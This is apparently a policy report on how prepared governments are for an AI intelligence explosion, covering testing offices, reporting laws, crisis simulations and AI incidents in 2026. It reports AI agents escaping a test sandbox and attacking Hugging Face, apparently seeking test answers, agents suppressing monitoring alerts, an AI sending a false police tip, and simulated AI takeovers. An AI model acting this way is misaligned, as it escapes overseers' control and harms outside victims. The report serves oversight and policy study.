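Nobody has good data on how many officials expect an intelligence explosion, but it is easier to check what their offices could do about one. Britain has the best-funded government testing body, and the European Union has the strongest legal powers. The United States has most of the leading companies, and its testing centre has no permanent head. No law in any of the three requires companies to report routinely the figures that would show an intelligence explosion beginning.

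### Detection, escalation and response

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) divides preparedness into three steps. Officials have to receive information about a threat (detection), someone has to recognise what it means and pass it to senior people (escalation), and those people have to be able to intervene in time (response).

The first scenario is an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. A company's AI already makes its research two to three times faster, and a new system raises this to about ten times. The safety team asks for a pause, but the company's leaders refuse because a less careful rival might catch up. Some employees want to warn the government but don't know whom to call. National security officials have heard of intelligence explosions but rank them below China and AI-enabled weapons. The scenario's starting point no longer looks far-fetched, since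 METR's central estimate for Anthropic this autumn was about twice the earlier pace.

Detection has weakened at the federal level since 2024. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about planned training runs, their security measures and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order, and Congress has not replaced it. Wasil and colleagues had thought even these requirements were too weak, because a company that noticed an alarming ability outside a formal test did not have to report it. They also proposed regular interviews with researchers at the top three to five companies, a hotline with trained staff, and government inspectors based inside the companies. METR's work at Anthropic resembles that of the proposed inspectors, but METR is a private nonprofit and works there because the company agreed to it.

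Concerns about automated AI research are particularly hard to escalate because the skill does not look dangerous. An official will immediately see the danger of a model that can help design a virus, but might be pleased to learn that a model is good at improving AI training. The best recent example of escalation working is in Britain, where AI Security Institute directors Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell wrote to the prime minister on 29 November and he read their letter aloud to MPs the next day.

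Wasil and colleagues want the government to halt work on the dangerous system within 48 hours, secure its weights and call in experts. They expect the government would then probably nationalise advanced AI development. Meeting that timetable requires plans with agreed triggers, regular drills and a clear division of duties. The US government now has the Super Intelligence Force and some voluntary advice to companies about drills, but neither sets a trigger for automated research. No federal statute specifically empowers an agency to halt a training run. A president would have to adapt an emergency law written for something else, and the company could challenge the order in court.

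### Three offices compared

| | Staff and leadership | Budget | Access to unreleased models | Publishing | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CAISSI (US)** | Small; acting director | $10 million a year | Voluntary | Has stopped publishing its test reports | None |
| **AI Security Institute (UK)** | Over 100 technical staff in 2025 | About $80 million a year | Voluntary | Publishes regularly | None |
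| **AI Office (EU)** | Over 125 staff in 2025, for all its work | Part of the European Commission's | Can demand information and access, mainly for models on the EU market | Must protect trade secrets | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |

According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, the government hired a director for CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute now also runs the centre as acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. It still publishes other work, such as the October guidance on control incidents that it wrote with two other agencies. The missing reports matter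 less to the White House, which can ask for the results, than to Congress, foreign governments and the public.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials might soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right, because a direct line to the White House would help the centre escalate concerns but give outsiders less reason to trust its findings.

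Britain's AI Security Institute is much healthier. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release and with recruiting top specialists for less than companies pay. It is part of a government department but publishes freely. One of its recent evaluations found that leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. This helps governments estimate how long only a few organisations would have a dangerous ability.

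The UK AI Security Institute's weakness is that it can test new models only if companies agree, and in September the White House asked them not to. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director wanted American agencies to examine OpenAI's and Anthropic's new models first. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not give the institute its Mythos 5.1 model, the second time in a month that it had declined to submit one. Seventeen days after the request became public, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed it (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

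This episode complicates Lord Tarassenko's proposal to make access compulsory. A British law would have stopped Anthropic from choosing to refuse access, but in this case the company would have faced opposite demands from two governments, one of which has jurisdiction over its headquarters. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to rely less on early access and to develop, among other things, ways of verifying what AI developers and AI agents do. Such tools would be valuable for a future treaty, but they would not help Britain find out what a Californian laboratory is doing in the near term.

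The EU's AI Office has far greater legal powers. Since August 2026 the Commission, acting through the office, has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model on the European market or withdraw it, and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But these powers are weakest over models that companies keep for their own research, and an intelligence explosion would probably start with such a model.

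American officials also have more power in practice than the table suggests. In July CNBC reported that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models, and had asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026)). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. So the government can restrict a model without a licensing law. But these restrictions all concerned who outside the company could have a finished model, so a company could comply with them and still run its own automated researchers at full speed.

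### One centre, several masters

CAISSI also shows how authority over AI is divided within the US government. It belongs to the Commerce Department, under Howard Lutnick. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report in The Information, around April Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. Since October, Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, has been responsible for coordinating AI policy across the government, while the NSA judges models' hacking ability under Executive Order 14409.

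The Information reported on 12 October that three of CAISSI's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. An unnamed White House official said "coordination problems" with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI. This is one side's account of a dispute.

Suppose a tester at CAISSI discovers that a new model can run a whole research project unaided. The acting director also runs another institute. Lutnick's department exists to promote American business, Cairncross's office deals with cyber threats, and Kratsios has warned against new international bodies that could slow innovation. The NSA has a formal role only if the model is also good at hacking. Clayton is supposed to coordinate them but might be the last to hear of the finding. Each might reasonably assume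 that telling the president was someone else's job, and the government's response could depend on the kind of bargaining that Allison described.

One advantage of overlap is that one office may consider a warning that another has dismissed. Moving three senior people to the White House could also get warnings to decision-makers faster. But the move would take experience away from a centre that has little to spare, and the centre has to detect a problem before anyone can escalate it.

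The reversal over British testing is hard to interpret for the same reason. Outsiders cannot tell whether the administration changed its mind or one group of officials won an argument with another.

### What companies have to report

Chan and colleagues criticize reporting laws for either covering internal research poorly or naming no indicators. The criticism applies to the three main sets of rules, though they fall short in different ways.

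California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their models. Its main duties apply to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model they use internally evades human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", such as a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers and gives the public a way to report incidents, similar to the hotline Wasil and colleagues wanted.

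Suppose that AI's share of a company's research rises from a quarter to nine tenths, and progress goes from twice the earlier pace to five times, without any accident. SB 53 would not count this as an incident. The company's quarterly summary would have to cover the change only if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by deaths, injuries and damage. The company could conclude that the risk was low and give the state neither figure. SB 53 therefore covers the right activity but doesn't require companies to report the right numbers. Its maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to the main duties.

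New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, closely follows California's law as amended, but it shortens the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours. It also sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. If AI progress became ten times faster, 72 hours would bring as much progress as a month does today, and 15 days as much as five months. Congress could override both state laws.

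The EU comes closest to naming an indicator. Its code of practice requires companies to forecast when their models will reach higher risk tiers, but the companies set the tiers themselves, and the rules may not cover models used only internally.

Other governments rely on requests. The Straits Times reports that Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers "must" report security incidents, but the task force has no statutory authority. In Britain, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, asked the AI minister in September which reporting requirements applied to incidents such as OpenAI's agents hacking the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government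 was planning changes to legislation and a new incident response system for AI security threats.

### The figures that governments would need

Chan and colleagues want governments and outside auditors to receive standard reports for judging how likely an intelligence explosion is, noticing when one starts, and checking that people remain in control.

| What companies would report | What it would reveal |
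|---|---|
| How they split research spending among people, computing power for experiments, and computing power for running AI researchers | A better estimate of r, and so whether the feedback loop would speed up or fade |
| How far computing power, data, hard-to-automate tasks and long training runs delay research | Whether a bottleneck would stop the loop even if r is above 1 |
| The share of research contributions that AI produces | How close the company is to full automation |
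| The pace of efficiency gains | Whether progress is accelerating |
| How they decide whether to use a new system more widely inside the company | Whether anyone could refuse before a risky system joins the research |
| Where AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions, and how people oversee it | Whether staff would notice a model steering the design of its successor |
| Incidents involving internal systems | Whether AI is already getting round its controls |

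Officials would need to read several of these measures together. Faster efficiency gains alone might only mean that a company had bought more chips or hired more people. If AI's share of the research had also risen, the feedback loop would be a more likely explanation.

A law that required companies to report "the share of research done by AI" would also need to define the term. Otherwise, a company could choose between figures as different as Anthropic's 80% for approved code and 26% for research and development. This is a good reason to develop a standard measure before legislators need one.

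The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that claims about AI safety still rest entirely on tests by companies or by evaluators the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, since the British institute also tests models. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to companies, so that a developer could not pick a lenient one. It prefers this to a new regulator partly because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies. However, the scheme would be voluntary and funded by fees from the companies that join, so a company with something to hide could presumably stay out.

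### Whether capacity can grow in an emergency

The small size of these offices may not matter much if governments can enlarge them quickly once leaders are frightened, and some evidence suggests they can. Britain set up its institute in November 2023, and within three years it had become a model for similar bodies in ten other countries. The Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting eleven days after Trump announced it. The White House did not wait for Congress before taking control over who could use new models. Aschenbrenner's example of the pandemic also supports this view.

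CAISSI is the best evidence that alarm does not automatically lead governments to build capacity. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems, the president gathered the heads of the leading companies at the White House, and even OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. In November it still had $10 million a year, and it had lost two directors since April. Governments may also build capacity only after the damage is done. The White House office for pandemic preparedness, which Wasil and colleagues take as a model, was created after COVID-19.

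Money is easier to provide than trained staff. Congress could match Britain's budget with a single vote, but new testers need training. If an office started with 30 experienced testers, and each tester, including new ones once trained, could train two recruits every three months, it would have 90 testers after three months and 270 after six. That would be very fast for a government, but at the tenfold pace, AI would advance as much in those six months as it would in five years at today's rate.

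Experienced people are also scarce, and companies want them. In her letter, Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest. A government that needed hundreds of specialists quickly would have to borrow many of them from the companies it was trying to oversee.

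Governments can issue orders much faster than they can gather the information needed to choose the right ones. A president could probably find some legal means of closing a data centre within days, but without good information might close the wrong one or act a month too late. A handful of officials could begin some of the preparation now. Monthly interviews at the five leading companies, as Wasil and colleagues suggest, would take only 60 visits a year.

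## What simulation exercises found

In simulated AI crises, officials and experts repeatedly found that they had no independent way to learn what an AI system could do and that nobody had prepared a plan. Most of the simulated crises were cyberattacks or pandemics, so the exercises are weaker evidence of how a government would handle the early months of an intelligence explosion.

### How a tabletop exercise works

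In a tabletop exercise, people play the officials who would handle an emergency. A facilitator gives them scripted news, and they have a limited time to ask questions and recommend a response, which nobody carries out. The facilitator then continues the scenario, which usually gets worse. The organisers mainly want to learn what the players ask for and where they get stuck.

RAND's "Day After AGI" sessions take two hours and need no preparation. The 10 to 16 players usually act as senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president, in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. By October 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the series. A later RAND web page, *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

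### An attack by AI agents, turn by turn

One of the nine scenarios, Robot Insurgency, is about loss of control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the four times RAND ran it, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 players, seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

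In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. All four groups discussed this question at length, because the best response to one culprit was incompatible with the best response to another. Players saw an attack by China as an act of war, and in that case wanted to deter or pre-empt a Chinese move against Taiwan. If AI agents were acting on their own, the United States would need China's help to lock down networks quickly.

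The players looked for measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating suspect data centres and better protecting military communications. They also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but didn't know which ones they were. Private companies owned most of the machines, some of which were foreign-made, and the players were unsure how the government could get them switched off. They relied on the Department of Homeland Security's standard list of critical sectors to decide which infrastructure to protect, but wanted far more detail.

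The second turn was set a week later. Investigators had by then confirmed that the attackers were AI agents that nobody controlled. The agents had spread through networks worldwide, were taking over factories, and did not communicate. Even knowing this, the players had no good way to respond. Their ideas for a counterattack ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and internet systems that officials would need to coordinate any response.

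All four groups wanted a channel to Beijing that diplomats had set up in advance. Some players also wanted rules of engagement for an enemy that exists mainly in computer networks. Two groups discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines. Some players saw this as civil defence, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

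Smith and colleagues concluded that the government needs a way to analyse AI systems quickly, backups for critical infrastructure, and a response plan written before the crisis. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. Presidents Trump and Xi have since agreed to hold talks on AI, which may narrow one of the gaps, but regular talks don't by themselves give officials a line to use in an emergency.

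The scenario does not test whether a warning would reach senior people, because 26 deaths had already brought the president's advisers together. Faster AI research might cause no deaths at first.

### When the developer has the facts

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions that dealt with AGI more directly. Players first heard that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announced that its system had crossed what the company considered the threshold for AGI, and asked for government support.

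The players had to decide whether to believe the company and whether China's timetable was realistic. They also disagreed about what was at stake. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China in return for an understanding with it. Everyone had received the same briefing, so better information alone would not have made this group act together.

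Players often recommended investing in AI companies and relaxing energy rules for them. The scenario encouraged this advice by featuring a rival spending heavily and an American company asking for help. If the company's safety team had asked for a pause instead, the same players might have given quite different advice.

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France had similar trouble getting reliable information. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. RAND Europe developed the sessions with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. In the scenario, criminals were using a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' government had funded its developer.

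The officials could not measure the model's risks themselves, so they relied on whatever the developer chose to share. Acting against the developer would have meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download, so the government's influence over the first company no longer helped. Because nobody had agreed beforehand on what counted as a national crisis, the officials spent time arguing about whether they were in one.

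### The Ottawa workshop

Canadian officials discussed an intelligence explosion at a one-day workshop on 26 March 2025. The Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted it with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry.

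The participants considered five scenarios for 2030 from *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota. In the mildest, AI progress had stalled. In others, automated AI research had accelerated itself until it produced superintelligence, which was controlled by several companies or states, by only one, or by nobody, depending on the scenario. The participants discussed each scenario's risks and possible policies but, unlike RAND's players, did not have to make decisions under time pressure.

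The group that discussed an uncontrolled superintelligence expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". It considered destroying electronics worldwide with electromagnetic pulses, and recognised that this would cause mass starvation. The group most strongly emphasised international agreements to stop anyone from building such a system.

Another group imagined a single superintelligence under American control. They thought the main danger was a nuclear attack by a rival trying to act before the gap grew too wide, and that rivals' beliefs about the system would matter more than whether it really was superintelligent. When participants considered the same scenario with China in control, they identified no benefits. Some explained the difference by noting that the United States was Canada's ally, so their answers partly reflect where they lived.

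In the closing session, participants asked for objective milestones and a planned response to each. But all five scenarios are set in 2030. In the most extreme ones, superintelligence already exists, so participants did not have to work out what Canada should do during the months when AI research was speeding up and there might still be time to intervene.

### Games that cover the whole race

Intelligence Rising is a longer game that does include those months. Typically, two teams play governments and two play technology companies, and a game lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and divides its AI research effort without knowing what the others will do. A facilitator then decides what happens.

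*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The players included students, think tank staff, insurers and employees of AI companies, and no government appears in the list of clients. Government policy in the games was usually slow and reactive. Companies stressed safety when talking to governments but often neglected it internally. Theft of AI secrets was very common. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI. Good outcomes almost always required rivals to cooperate.

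The rules may partly explain why governments seemed slow. The designers limited teams to two policy actions a turn to make attention scarce, with a separate allocation for research, so a government that seemed slow may have run out of moves. The three facilitators also helped design the game and later wrote the study, a limitation they acknowledge. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and had to rely more on memory for the rest.

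The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, runs games that begin much closer to superintelligence, in one case about nine months before it. One player played the AI systems, whose goals might or might not be compatible with human interests, and others played governments and companies. In that game, China's leaders were competent and feared human extinction, but they could not get the United States to agree to a pause, and the AI systems easily took over. In another game, the American government was competent and had the same fear. It led an international pause, and the humans won easily.

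Two games are too few to show that American leadership is decisive, and the second assumed a US government more capable and more worried than the players expected in reality. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, which recommends an international deal to delay superintelligence until 2040, drew partly on tabletop exercises. Such exercises can expose weaknesses in the plan, but a win under favourable assumptions is poor evidence that it would work. Players keep one another's identities confidential, so it is hard to know how many officials have taken part.

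### How much the results can show

Players tend to ask for whatever would solve the problem in front of them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants about a pandemic from an AI-generated virus. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance, which nobody needed in the Robot Insurgency exercise. Requests that recur across very different scenarios are therefore more informative. Players wanted an independent way to assess AI systems in the scenario where agents attacked infrastructure, the one where a company announced AGI, and the one where criminals misused a state-funded model.

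All four of RAND's groups asked for a channel to Beijing. If only half of all possible groups would do so, the chance of all four asking would be 1 in 16, or about 6%, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that the request is common. Public messaging came up in two of the four groups, which gives almost no information about how common it is, since the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 93% of groups. Both calculations treat the sessions as independent, although RAND used nearly the same script each time.

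Players also know that their decisions have no real consequences. They can propose an electromagnetic pulse weapon more easily because no hospital will lose power, and former officials have no department to defend. In one Robot Insurgency session, only one of the 12 players had worked in government. The exercises are therefore weak evidence of what a president or cabinet would decide.

Simulation exercises are useful for exposing gaps. If experienced players cannot work out who could order a company to switch off its robots, one session is enough to show that the question needs an answer. RAND mostly invited people who worked on AI policy, had shown an interest in it or came from national security agencies. This makes the players a poor sample for measuring awareness but strengthens the finding about plans. Even if a classified plan exists, it would be of little use in the first hours of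 a crisis if most of the people who would have to carry it out had never heard of it.

### Whether governments have run their own

RAND started its series independently and paid for it with its own income and donations, although serving officials have taken part. Britain's AI Security Institute helped to develop the European exercises, which were about criminals. The Ottawa workshop comes closest to a government's own exercise on loss of control or an intelligence explosion, because the Privy Council Office co-hosted it. Staff from Policy Horizons Canada, the Canadian government's foresight unit, led two of the discussion groups. The unit later published four scenarios of its own in *Foresight on AI* (2026), a written report to help policymakers question their assumptions.

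American officials and legislators have taken part in other exercises involving AI. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (2025), an article in a CIA journal, describes war games in which intelligence officers try out AI assistants. In July 2026, members of two House committees defended American ports and railways against an AI agent playing China in a simulated crisis over Taiwan (CSIS's *Red Kraken*). In both cases, people used AI as a tool, and nobody had to regain control of it.

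It is unclear whether any government has run its own full crisis exercise on loss of control or an intelligence explosion, since one could have done so in secret. Resources would not be much of an obstacle, since RAND's format needs only about a dozen people for two hours. A government could open the exercise with a report that one company's research had become five times faster, without any accident or deaths, and see who responded.

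## How governments responded to the AI incidents of 2026

In 2026, governments had to respond to real AI incidents as well as simulated ones. American officials could act within hours of a warning, but the warnings came from companies or victims, and most of the measures that followed were voluntary. Those measures mainly addressed hacking, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials would handle an intelligence explosion.

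### Mythos and the White House

Anthropic launched Mythos, a model with unusual hacking skills, in the week of 6 April. The company said the model could find and exploit weaknesses in "every major operating system and every major web browser", and chose not to release it broadly. RTÉ reported that Anthropic was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive uses with officials.

On Tuesday of that week, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called bank chiefs to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) notes that many of the bankers were already in town for another meeting, which partly explains how quickly they gathered. Ten days later, the White House held an introductory meeting with Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White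 House Says* (2026) reports that President Trump replied "I have no idea" when reporters asked him about it.

Other people in the White House were alarmed. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Raw Story's *Panicked White House scrambles as 'red flashing light' warns of insidious risk* (2026), a senior official called the episode a "red flashing light" and officials held urgent calls around the clock for days. In early May, the Commerce Department's testing centre announced it would test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from prioritising rapid innovation.

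The White House had also planned an executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review. In May its AI adviser, David Sacks, persuaded Trump to scrap the order at the last minute. This angered Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, who pushed Trump to sign a weaker version. On 2 June, eight weeks after the bankers' meeting, he signed Executive Order 14409, with its voluntary 30-day checks.

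Some of the most powerful people in the White House wanted stronger rules, but one adviser talked the president out of them. Graham Allison's model of bargaining among officials fits this much better than a model of the White House as a single actor that studied Mythos and judged the danger to be moderate.

The administration acted far more forcefully on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off worldwide within hours. The department cited a security concern that it did not disclose, which later turned out to be a narrow jailbreak. Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent about Anthropic's safety, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days.

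The order showed that an American official can take a leading model off the world market in an afternoon. It also covered foreign employees inside the United States, so it may have kept some of Anthropic's own researchers from using the models, but it did not limit AI research by American staff.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out attacks. About 700 AI agents got out of a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and took part in an attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face thinks the agents were looking for the test answers.

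One of the models involved was a version of GPT-5.6. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government had worked closely with OpenAI before that model's release on 9 July. The attack began the same day, according to a timeline in Fortune (2026). Officials had focused on what customers could do with the model, which gave no protection against what it might do inside OpenAI's own tests.

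Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on 13 July. Three days later it said it had reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was behind it (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). According to a Reuters investigation that Paganini (2026) summarises, OpenAI's staff read that announcement and found the evidence in their own logs over the following weekend. OpenAI said the investigation contained "several inaccuracies" but did not specify them. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed by 23 July (Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026)).

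The FBI therefore knew about the break-in before OpenAI knew that it had caused the incident. The FBI declined to comment, so it is unclear what it did with the information (Combs, 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). OpenAI had also missed several signs in earlier weeks that its models were breaking out of their test environments (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). California's reporting law would not have helped, because it excludes the kind of safety test that OpenAI was running (KQED, *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*).

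The incident was detected and reported because the victim had good security and a reason to call the police. If automated researchers slowly took over a company's work, there would be no victim to report it.

Members of Congress reacted within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that was taking dangerous actions its developer had not expected. Six House members from both parties proposed mandatory outside audits of the most powerful models, according to ifeng's *OpenAI模型失控引白宫关注，国会议员提出AI紧急关停法案* (2026). Trump was more hesitant on 29 July. "We're looking at controls," he said, but he did not want them to leave the country "second to China" (Mitchell, *Trump Reveals If He's Looking at AI Controls*, 2026).

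### Private talks and "ad hoc" policy

On 4 August the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and other companies to discuss its scheme for checking models before release. It would probably have held a meeting like this even without the July break-in, because Trump's June order had already set a deadline of 1 August. The White House did not plan to publish the scheme and had not done so by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

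Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. A Semafor columnist partly defended the government, arguing that it had little to hide because it had not yet worked out how to test the models. That may clear the administration of bad faith, but it suggests the government was still poorly prepared four months after Mythos.

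The day before the meeting, five Democratic senators complained to the administration about its "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". Their letter appears in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. Much of the letter is about business. The senators feared that customers would switch to Chinese models if they could lose access to American ones overnight. They also pointed out that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in because the safety filters on American models had blocked its requests.

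The senators wanted Congress to write clear standards into law, and mentioned "misalignment in the models themselves". They asked for answers on nine points, including which agencies decide, under what legal authority, and how a company can appeal. None of the nine points is about companies using AI to do AI research.

Improvising lets officials respond to dangers nobody listed in advance. The June suspension was fast partly because the department did not have to follow a published procedure. But without a policy written beforehand, nobody can rehearse the response, and companies cannot know what they should report.

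### A false tip in Philadelphia

A less serious incident took much longer to come to light. In July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam and apparently did no harm. Anthropic disclosed in October that Claude had taken unintended actions on several real websites. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", according to an October report in Fortune.

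The objection is fair even though the tip was harmless, because police who receive a false lead about a murder need to know quickly that it came from a machine, and only Anthropic could have told them. The federal Super Intelligence Force also complained about late notification that month. Stan reports that the force's first case, which began after a test model submitted visa applications, involved Anthropic too.

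### California goes to court

The strongest legal response came from the state of California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and for misleading the public about safety. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*).

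OpenAI answered that Bonta was singling it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified. It also said it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). It has a point about other companies, since Anthropic had disclosed by early August that its models had got into three organisations' systems, and Nolan (2026) reported that Meta had become the third company to disclose such a breach.

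Bonta is using general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance. The fines are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the fines would total $400,000. But a court could count violations differently. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits and change its practices.

The suit is unusual because it concerns what a company does in testing, before any customer has the model. If it succeeds, a state will have found a way to regulate internal use without a new AI law. Its effect on openness is harder to predict. Bonta relies partly on reports that OpenAI chose to publish, so other companies might publish less. But he is also suing over what OpenAI left out, so publishing less carries risk too.

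### How long each response took

| Event | Who told officials | Delay before officials knew | Main response | Delay before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mythos launch, April** | Anthropic | None | Warning to banks; order on voluntary checks | Same week; eight weeks |
| **Jailbreak concern, June** | Apparently Amazon | Unknown | Suspension of foreign access | Unknown, but Anthropic complied within hours |
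| **Hugging Face break-in, July: federal government** | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Up to 7 days for law enforcement, 14 for the White House | White House Accord (voluntary) | 70 days after OpenAI's announcement |
| **Hugging Face break-in, July: California** | Not public | Unknown | Subpoena; lawsuit | 71 and 118 days after OpenAI's announcement |
| **False tip in Philadelphia, July** | Anthropic | About two months | Public objection by police | Unclear |

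When AI agents acted without instructions, the first delays occurred inside the companies. OpenAI took more than a week to realise what its agents had done, and Anthropic took about two months to detect and report the false tip. Officials could not have shortened either delay without their own staff or monitoring inside the companies.

Governments responded fastest to dangers that a company had pointed out, using powers they already had. New rules took months, and the federal ones were voluntary.

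### What officials learned

Officials learned from the incidents that AI can hack very well and sometimes acts outside its instructions. Wiles, Bessent and others have met almost daily since the spring to discuss the risks, according to the Wall Street Journal. Their discussions have covered attacks on power grids and water systems, biological weapons and, especially after July, models operating outside human control. Representative Ted Lieu said in an article on his office's website that powerful systems can "go rogue" and "even resist human intervention". These are all risks of misuse or loss of control, which could arise even if AI research were not speeding up.

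Bonta's complaint goes slightly further. It cites OpenAI's findings that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Someone who accepted both findings, and also knew that the models are helping to make their successors more capable, could see the danger of an intelligence explosion. The complaint doesn't make that third point, and didn't need to, because Bonta's case is about broken promises and unsafe tests.

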